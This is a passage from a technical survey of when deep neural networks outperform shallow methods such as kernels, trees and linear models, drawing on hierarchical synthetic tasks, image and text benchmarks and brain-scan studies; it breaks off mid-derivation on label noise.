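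This happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of levels exceeds $\log_{3/2}(4tk^2/\delta)$ for a network with $t$ layers of width $k$. For 5 layers of 100 units and 99% confidence, the bound requires 42 levels, with pieces about $10^{-20}$ wide. Double-precision arithmetic can't resolve differences that small in most of the interval, so the guarantee is of little practical concern. The experiments are more worrying because they used only five levels. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor set. When the negatives were spread evenly over the levels, wide five-layer networks classified almost every point correctly, and deeper networks beat shallower ones. As the negatives moved to the finer levels, the accuracy of the best five-layer network fell drastically. On another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, the same shift seemed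 to make no difference to sufficiently wide networks.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that, in general, gradient descent will fail to train a deep network on any task where shallow networks can do almost no better than guessing. They proved this only for Cantor distributions. If it holds more widely, the biggest gaps that representation theory allows, where a deep model is perfect and shallow models are at chance, will not appear in practice. Deep networks would outperform shallow ones mainly on tasks that a shallow network can already partly solve.

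### A few relevant directions among many

Learning theory also has to explain why kernel methods nearly match neural networks on some image tasks and lose badly on others. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, proposed a model with $d$ input directions, of which only $d_0$ affect the target. These relevant directions may also vary more than the others, and $r^2$ is the ratio of the two variances. A kernel method that treats all directions alike then behaves as if the data had

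$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max(d_0,\; d/r^2)$$

dimensions. With somewhat more than $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,\ell}$ examples, it learns the part of the target that a polynomial of degree $\ell$ can express. It learns almost nothing of the rest until the sample approaches $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,\ell+1}$.

One of their simulations uses $d = 1{,}024$, $d_0 = 16$ and a polynomial target of degree 4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives the following sample sizes for the kernel method.

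| Variance of relevant directions, relative to the rest | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 2 | Examples for degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,384 | 268 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

In the bottom row, the kernel method does about as well as it would if it were given the 16 directions that matter. In the top row, those directions do not stand out, and the task is hopeless for the kernel method. The target has the same form in all three rows, so the kernel method's difficulty comes entirely from how the inputs are distributed.

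A neural network can align its units with the 16 relevant directions. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the number of units it needs to approximate the target depends on $d_0$ and not on $r$, but they have no matching theorem for the number of training examples. They cite a special case in which the target is a single neuron. A one-neuron network learns it from roughly $d\log d$ examples, or about 7,000 for $d=1{,}024$, while the kernel's error stays well above zero for any sample size polynomial in $d$. For the general case they rely on simulations, in which the kernel's error was much higher than the network's and rose quickly as the relevant directions became less prominent. The network's error also rose, though more slowly, and the theory does not explain why.

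Ghorbani and colleagues then tested the idea on photographs. In natural images, most of the variation is in coarse patterns of light and dark, which also carry most of the information about the label. Kernel methods should therefore do well, but get worse if the fine detail starts to vary as much as the coarse patterns. The researchers added random fine-grained noise to the training and test images of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The network and the kernel methods had similar accuracy before the noise was added. Adding noise made all of them less accurate, but the accuracy of the kernel methods fell much faster.

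They repeated this on greyscale pictures of airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10. On the original images, the network was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the kernel method, a difference of 12 of the 2,000 test pictures, which could easily be chance. When the added noise was three times as large as the image, the difference was 4.5 points, or 90 pictures. The noise is in the inputs, not the labels, and it hides the relevant directions among irrelevant ones.

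The networks in these two noise experiments had only one hidden layer, so their advantage came from feature learning, not depth. The kernel in the airplane and cat comparison was the neural tangent kernel, which describes an extremely wide network with the same architecture whose weights barely move during training. Researchers call this "lazy" training. Unlike a lazy network, an ordinary network changes its representation to suit the target.

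### Layers of synonyms

A task on which depth itself matters needs features built out of other features. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, designed such a task, the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates each input from its label, in the way a grammar generates a sentence:

1. Pick one of $n_c$ class labels.
2. Replace the label with a group of $s$ high-level symbols, chosen at random from $m$ groups that all stand for that label. These interchangeable groups are synonyms.
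3. Replace each of those symbols with a group of $s$ lower-level symbols, again chosen from $m$ synonyms.
4. Repeat until there have been $L$ rounds of replacement. The input is the final string of $d=s^L$ symbols.

The rules are random but stay fixed for the whole dataset, and no group can stand for two different symbols. The learner receives only the final strings and their labels.

In a small invented example with three classes and two levels, each class or capital letter can be replaced by any of three synonyms ($m=3$), each a pair of symbols ($s=2$). At the top level, class 1 becomes PQ, PR or RP; class 2 becomes QP, QQ or RR; and class 3 becomes PP, QR or RQ. At the second level, each capital letter becomes a pair of small letters.

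| Hidden symbol | Pairs that stand for it | Class 1, if the string starts with one of them | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | aa, ab, cb | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Q | ba, bb, ac | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| R | ca, cc, bc | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The strings "aaca" and "cbbc" differ in every position, but both come from PR and so belong to class 1. Changing one letter of "aaca" gives "aaaa", which comes from PP and belongs to class 3. Similarity between strings therefore predicts the label poorly, and a method that compares whole inputs must be trained on a large share of all possible strings.

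The table also shows that strings starting with "aa", "ab" or "cb" have exactly the same class probabilities, because all three pairs stand for P. A learner can therefore group the synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs in each class, without seeing the hidden symbols. It can then replace each pair with one symbol, which halves the length of the string, and repeat the process at the next level up.

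The number of examples this takes follows from comparing two quantities. There are $mv$ possible groups at the bottom level, where $v$ is the number of different symbols. Within one class, $m^L$ sequences of choices lead to a given position, so each group arises in about $m^L/(mv)$ ways. Since the rules are random, the true frequencies differ by a relative amount of about $(m^L/mv)^{-1/2}$, which is the signal. In a sample of $P$ strings, each group appears about $P/(n_c m v)$ times per class in that position, which gives a relative sampling error of about $(P/n_c m v)^{-1/2}$. The two are equal when

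$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L$$

Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every patch of the input. They found that this formula predicted the sample size at which the networks' error fell to a tenth of the error from random guessing. Fully connected networks with enough layers behaved similarly. At the same sample size, replacing one synonym with another stopped affecting the networks' internal representations, as the counting argument predicts.

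Networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed share of all the strings that the grammar can produce, whose number is

$$P_{\max} = n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$$

With eight classes, eight symbols, eight synonyms and pairs, the formulas give:

| Levels | Length of input | Examples for a deep network | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281 trillion |

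Adding another level multiplies the number of examples the deep network needs by eight, but squares the number of possible inputs. With three levels, even a tenth of the possible inputs is 1.7 million examples, about 400 times what the deep network needs. The reported measurements for one-hidden-layer networks come from two-level hierarchies, so the comparison at three and four levels is an extrapolation.

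Two further experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues show that depth is not enough. They trained deep networks in the lazy regime, with an architecture that matched the hierarchy exactly, and the networks again needed a number of examples exponential in the input length. They also changed the rules so that every group was equally common in every class, which removes the signal. Deep networks trained normally on this altered task stayed close to random guessing, in some cases even after seeing over 90% of all possible inputs. The simplest version of the task is parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A small deep network can compute parity, but gradient descent can't learn it efficiently. This fits the conjecture of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, since here too a deep network learns the layered rule only if simple statistics already reveal part of it.

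Cagnetta and colleagues did a rough check of the formula on CIFAR-10. With 10 classes, 3 levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. The agreement is weak evidence because the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses and the range is wide.

### Proofs and extensions from 2025 and 2026

The original sample-size formula came from experiments and a heuristic argument. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved the part about deep networks, showing that under mild conditions an $L$-layer convolutional network can learn the task from about $m^L$ examples, apart from smaller factors. Their procedure is more artificial than ordinary training, because the network groups its inputs in the same way as the hierarchy, and each layer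 learns separately, from the bottom up, to predict the label from the first group at its level. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples is still a conjecture.

Some real features are much more common than others, and the original model produces an unrealistically sudden drop in error. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) makes some rules much more frequent than others, like words in a language. If the $k$-th most common rule at one level has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, the error stays high until the sample size $P$ is well above $v\,m^{L-1}$, then falls in proportion to $P^{-a/(1+a)}$. For $a=1$, four times as much data halves the error. The hierarchy therefore determines the length of the plateau, after which the error falls at a rate set by the rare rules.

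*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) removes another simplification, fixed group sizes, by letting the rules produce groups of different lengths. A symbol's position then no longer determines which group it belongs to. The required sample size is still a power of the number of rules and symbols, and experiments with both convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models, matched this prediction.

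Extra labels can make much deeper hierarchies learnable. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) traces the $m^L$ cost to the long chain of rules between the lowest-level groups and the class label. Labels for intermediate features shorten that chain. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) considered training data with labels for wheels, windows and curves as well as cars, where each label is a simple function of simpler ones. He proved that residual networks, in which each layer adds to the output of the one before, can then learn hierarchies of any depth from a polynomial number of examples. Without the intermediate labels, some of these tasks are probably intractable, because the final label could depend on something like a cryptographic function.

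*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) connects the hierarchy results with those on relevant directions. It studies targets that combine several inputs into a few features, then combine those features into even fewer. Each trained layer reduces the effective dimension of the problem for the next layer, and a network with one hidden layer can do this only once.

### Feature learning without depth

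Ordinary deep networks both learn features and stack layers, which makes it hard to tell which of the two is responsible for a good result. The recursive feature machine separates them, because it learns features without stacked layers. It finds the input directions that matter by computing the average gradient outer product of its fitted predictor $f$ over the $n$ training examples,

$$M = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\mathsf T},$$

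and for the next fit it measures distances as $\sqrt{(x-x')^{\mathsf T}M(x-x')}$, usually after taking the square root of the matrix $M$.

The eight leaves from the complexity measures show the effect. Suppose the first fit depends only on length minus width. Then $M$ is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and differences in overall size no longer count. The distance between leaves A1 and A2 falls from 2.8 to 0, while A1 and B1 are 2 apart. Every leaf now has its own species as its nearest neighbour, so N3 drops from 1 to 0.

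*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* supports the choice of $M$. It found that the same calculation, applied to a trained neural network, closely approximates the feature matrix the network has formed in its weights. If that matrix captures most of what networks gain from feature learning, a kernel method with the right $M$ should be able to match them on many tasks.

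In *xRFM*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and Belkin (2025) tested a method for tables, also called xRFM, that combines feature-learning kernels with a tree structure so that the learned features can differ between parts of the data. They compared it with 31 other methods on the TALENT benchmark, including boosted trees and TabPFNv2, a tabular foundation model. xRFM had the best overall performance on the 100 regression datasets. On the 200 classification datasets, it did better than boosted trees and was competitive with the best methods. These results show that a method without stacked layers could match or beat the deep methods available in mid-2025 on a large collection of tables. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of feature learning from that of the tree.

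Theory so far covers only the simplest recursive feature machines. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, showed that a recursive feature machine restricted to linear models generalises iteratively reweighted least squares, an established statistical method for finding simple explanations of data. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, added a sample-size guarantee for noisy data. The error in the learned features shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Neural networks still have an advantage on some tasks, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the recursive feature machine to narrow the gap on mathematical problems with corrupted data.

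The basic recursive feature machine should be unable to learn the Random Hierarchy Model, because $M$ can only stretch, shrink or merge directions of the original input. In the small grammar above, the machine would have to treat "aa", "ab" and "cb" as the same. With a separate 0-or-1 input for each letter in each position, merging "aa" with "ab" makes "a" and "b" equivalent in second position, and merging "ab" with "cb" makes "a" and "c" equivalent in first position. The machine would then also treat "ac" and "cc" as the same, although one stands for Q and the other for R. A non-linear layer can avoid this by creating a new feature for each pair. So this kind of feature learning is enough when the target depends on a few directions, but not when it depends on layers of synonyms. This is an inference from how the method works, and running recursive feature machines on the hierarchy task would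 test it directly.

### What to expect on real datasets

Taken together, these results predict which methods should do well on which kinds of data, given a moderate sample.

| Structure of the task | Standard kernel method | One hidden layer, or recursive feature machine | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few relevant directions, which dominate the variation | good | good | good |
| Few relevant directions, hidden among many others | poor | good | good |
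| Layers of synonyms, with groups that correlate with the label | poor | poor | good |
| Layers of synonyms without such correlations | poor | poor | poor |

The performance gap should be large only for data in the third row. In the second row, a standard kernel method is less accurate than a deep network, but a recursive feature machine should match the deep network, and so should boosted trees if the relevant directions are single columns. Photographs are an obvious candidate for the third row, and so is text, since letters form words and words form phrases. A table of age, income and blood pressure has less obvious layering, so its gap should usually be small. The theory's prediction for boosted trees on layered data is less certain, because the experiments on the Random Hierarchy Model compared deep networks with one-hidden-layer and lazy networks, not with trees.

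The stripes don't fit neatly into any row. A deep network can represent them compactly but may have trouble learning them, while a decision tree or nearest-neighbour rule needs only several training examples in each stripe. The accuracy gap on such data could well be negative.

On layered data, the gap should also depend on the sample size. In the three-level example with eight classes, both kinds of network should perform close to chance with 100 examples. With around 4,000, the deep network's error should be below 9%, against about 87% for a network with one hidden layer. With many millions, the shallow network should catch up. These transitions would be more gradual if some rules were more common than others, and shallow methods usually do much better than chance on real photographs, so a gap of nearly 80 points is unlikely outside a synthetic dataset.

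## Evidence from images, text and brain scans

On real images, deep networks beat shallow methods by between less than half a percentage point and about 20 points. The table covers four standard image datasets: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs). The first three have ten classes each, while the usual version of ImageNet has 1,000. The ImageNet scores are top-5 accuracies, which count a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

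| Collection | Strong shallow score | Strong deep score | Gap in points | Shallow errors for each deep error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% (Gaussian kernel) | 99.0% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8,000 training images | 85.6% (kernel) | 89.1% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% (convolutional kernel, 2023) | 99.4% (by 2021) | 8.2 | 15 |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 74.3% (hand-designed features, 2011) | 94.1% (ResNet-152, 2015) | 19.8 | 4.4 |

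The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST scores are ordinary baselines, not records. Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, trained linear, kernel and deep models on both collections as a reference for their work on brain scans. Their Gaussian kernel machine reached 96.8% on MNIST, which would make the gap 2.2 points, but they cite an earlier score of 98.6% for the same kind of machine, so most of that gap came from a weak baseline. On Fashion-MNIST, they report 85.6% for their best kernel machine, although their learning-curve figures imply 86.4% for another one, which would reduce the gap to 2.7 points.

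The shallow score on CIFAR-10 comes from a kernel modelled on a convolutional network, a type of network that can detect a feature such as a dog's ear anywhere in an image. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) showed how to compute the neural tangent kernel for convolutional networks. The resulting kernel machine, whose features are fixed, trailed the matching ordinary network by 6 points. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues reached 91.2% with a kernel of this type by spreading the computation over many processors and enlarging the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images.

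The deep score of 99.4% is the best that Pope and colleagues listed in 2021. Networks usually reach that level only after pretraining on millions of other photographs, so the 8-point gap reflects extra data as well as depth. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024), in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, report that more ordinary networks score over 94%, about 3 points ahead of the fixed kernel. They also built a kernel machine that scored 94.5%. It is deep because it learns a new similarity function in each of several layers, but it has no neurons. The fixed kernels therefore seem to score lower because they don't learn features, which methods other than neural networks can also do.

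Even so, 91.2% is high accuracy for a method with fixed features. Photographs are evidently easier to learn with fixed features than data from the Random Hierarchy Model, on which lazy networks needed exponentially many examples.

The ImageNet scores come from older models. Before convolutional networks, a leading approach described small patches of an image by the directions of their edges and pooled the descriptions into one long list of numbers for a classifier. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019) reports an accuracy of 74.3% for an average of several such models, 79.1% for AlexNet, the 2012 network that drew most vision researchers to deep learning, and 94.1% for ResNet-152. AlexNet was less than 5 points ahead of the hand-designed features, and three more years of work on deep networks added another 15. Later networks score higher. The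 shallow score may also be out of date, because *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021) reports that nobody had yet tried several of the leading kernel methods on ImageNet.

Fixed features do much worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Classifiers that use wavelet scattering, a cascade of preset filters that respond to edges and textures at several scales, reach about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) reported that the supervised networks of the time were about 10 points more accurate. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on scattering features has a top-5 accuracy of only 44.7%. Replacing the linear classifier with a two-hidden-layer network raises this to 65.3%, and adding a learned dictionary of patterns before that network raises it to 81.0%, slightly above AlexNet. Convolution without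 learning adds little, since convolutional networks with random weights label only about 20% of ImageNet pictures correctly on the first guess.

### Raising complexity in controlled steps

MNIST and ImageNet differ in image size, number of classes, number of examples and other ways, so the table can't show which property widens the gap. Some researchers have varied one property at a time, but their experiments compare neural networks with each other, not with kernel machines or trees, so they give only indirect evidence about the gap.

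Konuk and Smith (2019), in *An empirical study of the relation between network architecture and complexity*, trained residual networks of different depths and widths on subsets of the full ImageNet archive with increasing numbers of classes, up to 3,761. Each time they multiplied the number of classes by a given factor, accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points, and it fell faster for small networks. Part of the fall is mechanical, because random guessing is right half the time with two classes and 0.03% of the time with 3,761.

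When each class had about 400 images, the advantage of larger networks grew with the number of classes. When Konuk and Smith instead fixed the total at 100,000 images, leaving about 27 per class at the largest number of classes, large and small networks began to converge at low accuracy. More classes seem to favor larger networks only if the total number of images also grows. Konuk and Smith used a single ordering of the classes and did not complete all the planned repetitions.

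Nandakumar, Tagade and Liu (2023), in *Why do CNNs excel at feature extraction?*, kept the number of classes at ten and varied how many different-looking examples each class contained. They picked between 1 and 32 prototype pictures per class from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, then pasted them at random positions onto larger backgrounds of random pixels. Every training set had 320 images per class. They compared a network with two convolutional layers to a network with one, both followed by ordinary layers. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

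| Prototypes per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two convolutional layers | 100 | 100 | 94 | 83 | 80 | 84 |
| Digits, one convolutional layer | 99 | 90 | 88 | 73 | 63 | 54 |
| Clothing, two convolutional layers | 100 | 100 | 95 | 92 | 80 | 80 |
| Clothing, one convolutional layer | 100 | 100 | 95 | 88 | 76 | 76 |

With 32 prototypes, the network with more layers leads by 30 points on digits but only 4 on clothing. The digit result is unreliable because the smaller network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27 points over five training runs, some of which probably failed. Nandakumar and colleagues also proved that a network with one convolutional layer can solve every task of this type without error, so the falling scores reflect the difficulty of learning the rule from 320 images, or ten per prototype when there are 32.

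A method that compares raw pixels would probably have lost accuracy sooner. The pasted picture can appear in 169 positions, so 32 prototypes give 5,408 combinations per class. Two copies of the same prototype in different positions have few matching pixels. Dell (2024), in *Deep Learning for Economists*, describes a similar problem for linear classifiers, which have one weight per pixel for each class. Since horses face both ways in photographs, a plot of the weights for "horse" may show an animal with two heads.

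Complexity can also rise beyond what deep networks can learn. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, generated images with cellular automata, which fill a grid row by row. A fixed lookup table determines each cell's colour from the colours of the cell above it and that cell's $k$ nearest neighbours. With $n_s$ possible colours, the table has $n_s^{1+k}$ entries, and Lei and colleagues define the entropy of the rule as the logarithm of that number:

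$$S = (1+k)\ln n_s$$

The simplest rules have two colours, two neighbours and eight entries, so their entropy $S$ is 2.1. For each rule, three well-known convolutional networks had to distinguish 4,000 images made by the rule from 4,000 copies with shuffled pixels. The networks learned simple rules almost perfectly but started to fail as the entropy approached 10, and their accuracy then fell quickly to chance. Retraining all the layers, instead of only the last ones, raised the threshold but did not remove it.

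An entropy of 10 corresponds to a table with about 22,000 entries, which is applied about 50,000 times per image. A program that knew which neighbours mattered could therefore reconstruct most of the table from a few images, so the networks did not fail for lack of information. A likelier reason is that in a random table of this size, a cell's colour has almost no correlation with any single neighbour, so gradient descent lacks the simple statistics it seems to need. If so, the performance gap would stop growing with complexity and shrink to zero past the threshold, or turn negative if the shallow method happened to suit the rule.

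Lei and colleagues also made images in which one rule generated the left part and another the right. The networks' accuracy on these images mostly matched their accuracy on the simpler rule alone, even when that rule covered only a fifth of the image. A high score on a complex-looking dataset may therefore mean only that the network learned an easy pattern in it.

### Text and the effect of pretraining

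The classic shallow approach to text counts how often each word occurs and feeds the counts to a simple classifier. The counts are sparse (mostly zero) because any one document uses only a small part of the vocabulary. They also ignore word order. "The food was good, not bad" and "the food was bad, not good" have identical counts, so no classifier given only the counts can distinguish them, even a deep network. Counting pairs of neighbouring words does distinguish them, but there are far more pairs than words, and each pair is much rarer.

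A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Dell writes that learning from examples has repeatedly and greatly outperformed hand-written features on text and images. In machine translation, a neural network that a few people developed in a few months outperformed statistical rules that large numbers of researchers had refined for decades. The gain should be smaller for tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, where a few telltale words are often enough.

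Much of deep learning's advantage on text comes from pretraining. A language model is usually first trained to predict missing words in an enormous collection of unlabelled text. Dell explains that a researcher can then add a classification layer and adjust the model with a few hundred to a few thousand labelled examples, far fewer than training from scratch would take. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled restaurant reviews and the word "insipid" occurs in one review out of 5,000. The word probably won't appear in the labelled reviews, in which case a word-count model can't use it later. But the pretraining text contains it many times, in sentences that also use "bland" and "tasteless".

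The usual comparison on text therefore doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because only the deep method was trained on the extra text. To separate the two effects, one could compare a pretrained network with the same architecture trained only on the labelled documents, then compare the network without pretraining with a word-count model. Pretraining also changes how the gap depends on sample size. It should help most when labels are scarce, which is when a deep network trained from scratch is weakest.

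General-purpose chatbots can classify text without labelled examples. In Dell's comparisons, classifiers trained for the specific task usually did better than OpenAI's GPT models, although both did well on straightforward tasks. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so this ranking may no longer hold.

### Parity on brain scans, and the reply

Schulz and colleagues tested whether the gains from depth on photographs carry over to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain. They used data from 9,300 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, who had both structural scans (showing anatomy) and functional scans (recording activity over time). To match the ten classes of MNIST, they divided them into ten groups by age and sex. They then trained three linear models, three kernel machines and three kinds of neural network to predict the group, using training sets of 100 to 8,000 people.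 The table gives some of the accuracies in percent, where guessing would score 10.

| Input | Logistic regression, 100 examples | Logistic regression, 1,000 | Logistic regression, 8,000 | Gaussian kernel, 8,000 | Convolutional network, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.6 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.3 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 89.1 |
| Brain, 164 regional measurements | 26.0 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 37.4 | – |
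| Brain, one slice through the middle | – | – | 37.6 | – | 36.5 |

On both reference collections, kernels became more accurate than linear models as the training set grew, and convolutional networks became more accurate than kernels. On brain scans, the three families were almost always statistically indistinguishable at every sample size. Fully connected networks did no better than linear models on the regional measurements, and convolutional networks were about a point less accurate than logistic regression on the slices. The linear models were still improving steadily at 8,000 people, so they had not yet reached the best accuracy possible with a linear rule.

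Several checks make it unlikely that the brain-scan result is due to a simple mistake. The same convolutional networks beat kernel and linear models at detecting cancer in tissue slides. Random forests and boosted trees did no better than linear models on the brain data. The parity between deep and shallow models also held when Schulz and colleagues predicted age alone, sex alone, fluid intelligence, household income or household size.

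Schulz and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The first is that software aligns brain scans to a common template, so a given structure is always in about the same place, and the ability to recognise a pattern anywhere in the image may be of little use. The second is that the scans may be too noisy. When they reduced each MNIST digit to eight numbers and added more and more random noise, the kernels' lead over linear models disappeared and accuracy stopped levelling off, as with the brain scans. This fits the noise explanation but doesn't confirm it, since other causes could produce the same curves.

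Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, objected that most of these experiments had given the networks regional measurements or single slices, leaving them little to learn features from. They repeated the ten-group task with 12,314 people from the UK Biobank and trained convolutional networks on whole three-dimensional maps of grey matter. They trained the linear and kernel models on the same maps, compressed with three standard techniques. With 10,000 training examples, the networks reached 58.2% accuracy and the best shallow model 51.2%. Shallow models did as well as the networks when given the features a trained network had learned, so the advantage came from the features rather than the final classifier.

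Schulz and colleagues had tested one three-dimensional network during peer review and found that it predicted age no better than a linear model, with an R squared of 0.61 for both. Abrol and colleagues traced the network's score to a coding error that swapped the true and predicted ages. The code therefore divided the squared errors by the variation in the predictions, which is usually smaller than the variation in the true ages. For example, if well-calibrated predictions have a correlation of 0.85 with true age, the correct R squared is 0.72 and the swapped version is 0.62. With the error fixed, the network clearly outperformed the shallow models.

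Predicting sex from a scan is another check on the objection, because three research groups compared deep networks on whole scans with shallow models on different inputs. The third comparison comes from *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, which introduced the network that Schulz and colleagues used in their three-dimensional test.

| Comparison | Input to the shallow model | Shallow accuracy | Deep accuracy | Gap in points |
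|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accurate brain age prediction* | summary measurements | 88.4% | 99.5% | 11.1 |
| Abrol and colleagues | random projections of the whole map | 97.5% | 98.3% | 0.9 |
| Schulz and colleagues | 1,024 principal components | 98.0% | 98.9% | 0.9 |

The training sets ranged from 8,000 to 10,000 people, and the test sets differed, so small differences between rows mean little. But the shallow models in the last two rows are about 10 points better than the one in the first. Abrol and colleagues were right that summary measurements discard useful information, but a linear model can use most of that information when given a compressed version of the whole scan. Only about a point of the gap on this task seems to require a deep network. The 7-point lead on the ten-group task might also shrink if the shallow models had a better input, since Abrol and colleagues did not try principal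 components.

### Later tests on brain scans

Studies with fewer patients have had mixed results. In *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms*, deep learning predicted stroke severity from scans better than linear methods did with 900 training patients, equally well with 300 and worse with 100. For Alzheimer's disease, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* found that logistic regression on brain volumes reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on patients and healthy people) of 82.0%. An ordinary convolutional network scored from 71.3% on the least processed scans to 82.1% on scans stripped of the skull and warped to a template, so preprocessing helped the network with this little data. A version trained to focus on brain tissue reached 86.2%, but its score varied by about 6 points between test splits.

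Pretraining can partly make up for a lack of data. *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI* (2026) trained three networks on a small set of scans. A two-dimensional network pretrained on other images had an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.58 for one trained from scratch and 0.525 for a three-dimensional network, which was no better than chance. Networks pretrained on brain scans have been less impressive so far. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compared several of them with a four-layer convolutional network trained from scratch, on 41 combinations of task and scan type. The existing pretrained networks did not consistently beat the four-layer network, but the paper's new one did.

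Behaviour and cognition are harder to predict than age or sex, but deep and shallow models have mostly predicted them about equally well, consistent with what Schulz and colleagues reported. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), two linear models, a random forest and a neural network all had an R squared between 0.24 and 0.25 on the same MRI features.

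In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026) predicted cognitive scores for 955 people from functional brain scans and found that a shallow method was much more accurate than a deep one. The shallow method was a kernel method that used the correlations between the activity of different brain regions, and its predictions correlated at 0.39 with the true scores. The deep one was BrainLM, a network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of such scans. Its correlation was 0.05 with 111 million parameters and close to zero with 650 million.

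Marraffini and colleagues blame the pretraining task for BrainLM's weaker predictions. Heartbeat, breathing and head movement account for much of the signal in a functional scan, so a network that learns to reconstruct the scan mostly learns to reproduce their effects. When they trained BrainLM further to preserve particular patterns of joint activity between brain regions, its predictions became as good as those the kernel method made from simple correlations, but not better.

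The outcome also depends on what researchers try to predict. *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (2025) compared pretrained networks with a simple baseline built on the same kind of regional correlations. On four datasets of psychiatric and neurological diagnoses, the networks did not reliably beat the baseline. But most of them beat it at identifying what a person was doing or looking at during the scan.

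## How sample size and noise limit the gap

Deep and shallow models may tie on brain scans because the outcomes are noisy, because the samples are small, or because a simple rule is nearly as good as a complicated one. Each explanation corresponds to one part of a model's test error. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error that any model could reach, $R_F$ the lowest error within the class of models that a method searches (all straight boundaries, for example), and $R$ the error of the model that training actually produces. Then

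$$R = R^* + (R_F - R^*) + (R - R_F)$$

The first part of a model's error is the irreducible error, which remains because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. The second is the approximation error, which comes from using a model class that is too simple for the target. The third is the estimation error, which comes from having too little data to choose a model well, or from training that fails to find a good one. For a fixed model class, more data can reduce only the third part.

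The irreducible error is the same for every method, so it cancels in the performance gap. If $A$ is the approximation error and $E$ the estimation error,

$$\text{gap} = (A_{\text{shallow}} - A_{\text{deep}}) - (E_{\text{deep}} - E_{\text{shallow}})$$

A complex target can make the first bracket large, but with few rows the second may be just as large. If the outcome is mostly chance, there is little to gain from either. If the lowest possible error is 40% and logistic regression has an error of 42%, no deep network can beat it by more than 2 percentage points, however complicated the best rule is.

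Higher estimation error can be worth accepting. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) compared three shallow methods on 109 datasets using the F-score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Random forests fell from 0.99 on training data to 0.84 on test data, and logistic regression from 0.87 to 0.79. The forests overfitted almost twice as much but still scored higher on new cases.

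### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose random errors flip a share $r$ of the test labels in a two-class task. A model with true accuracy $a$ gets credit when it is right and the label is intact, and also when it is wrong and the label is too. Its measured accuracy is therefore

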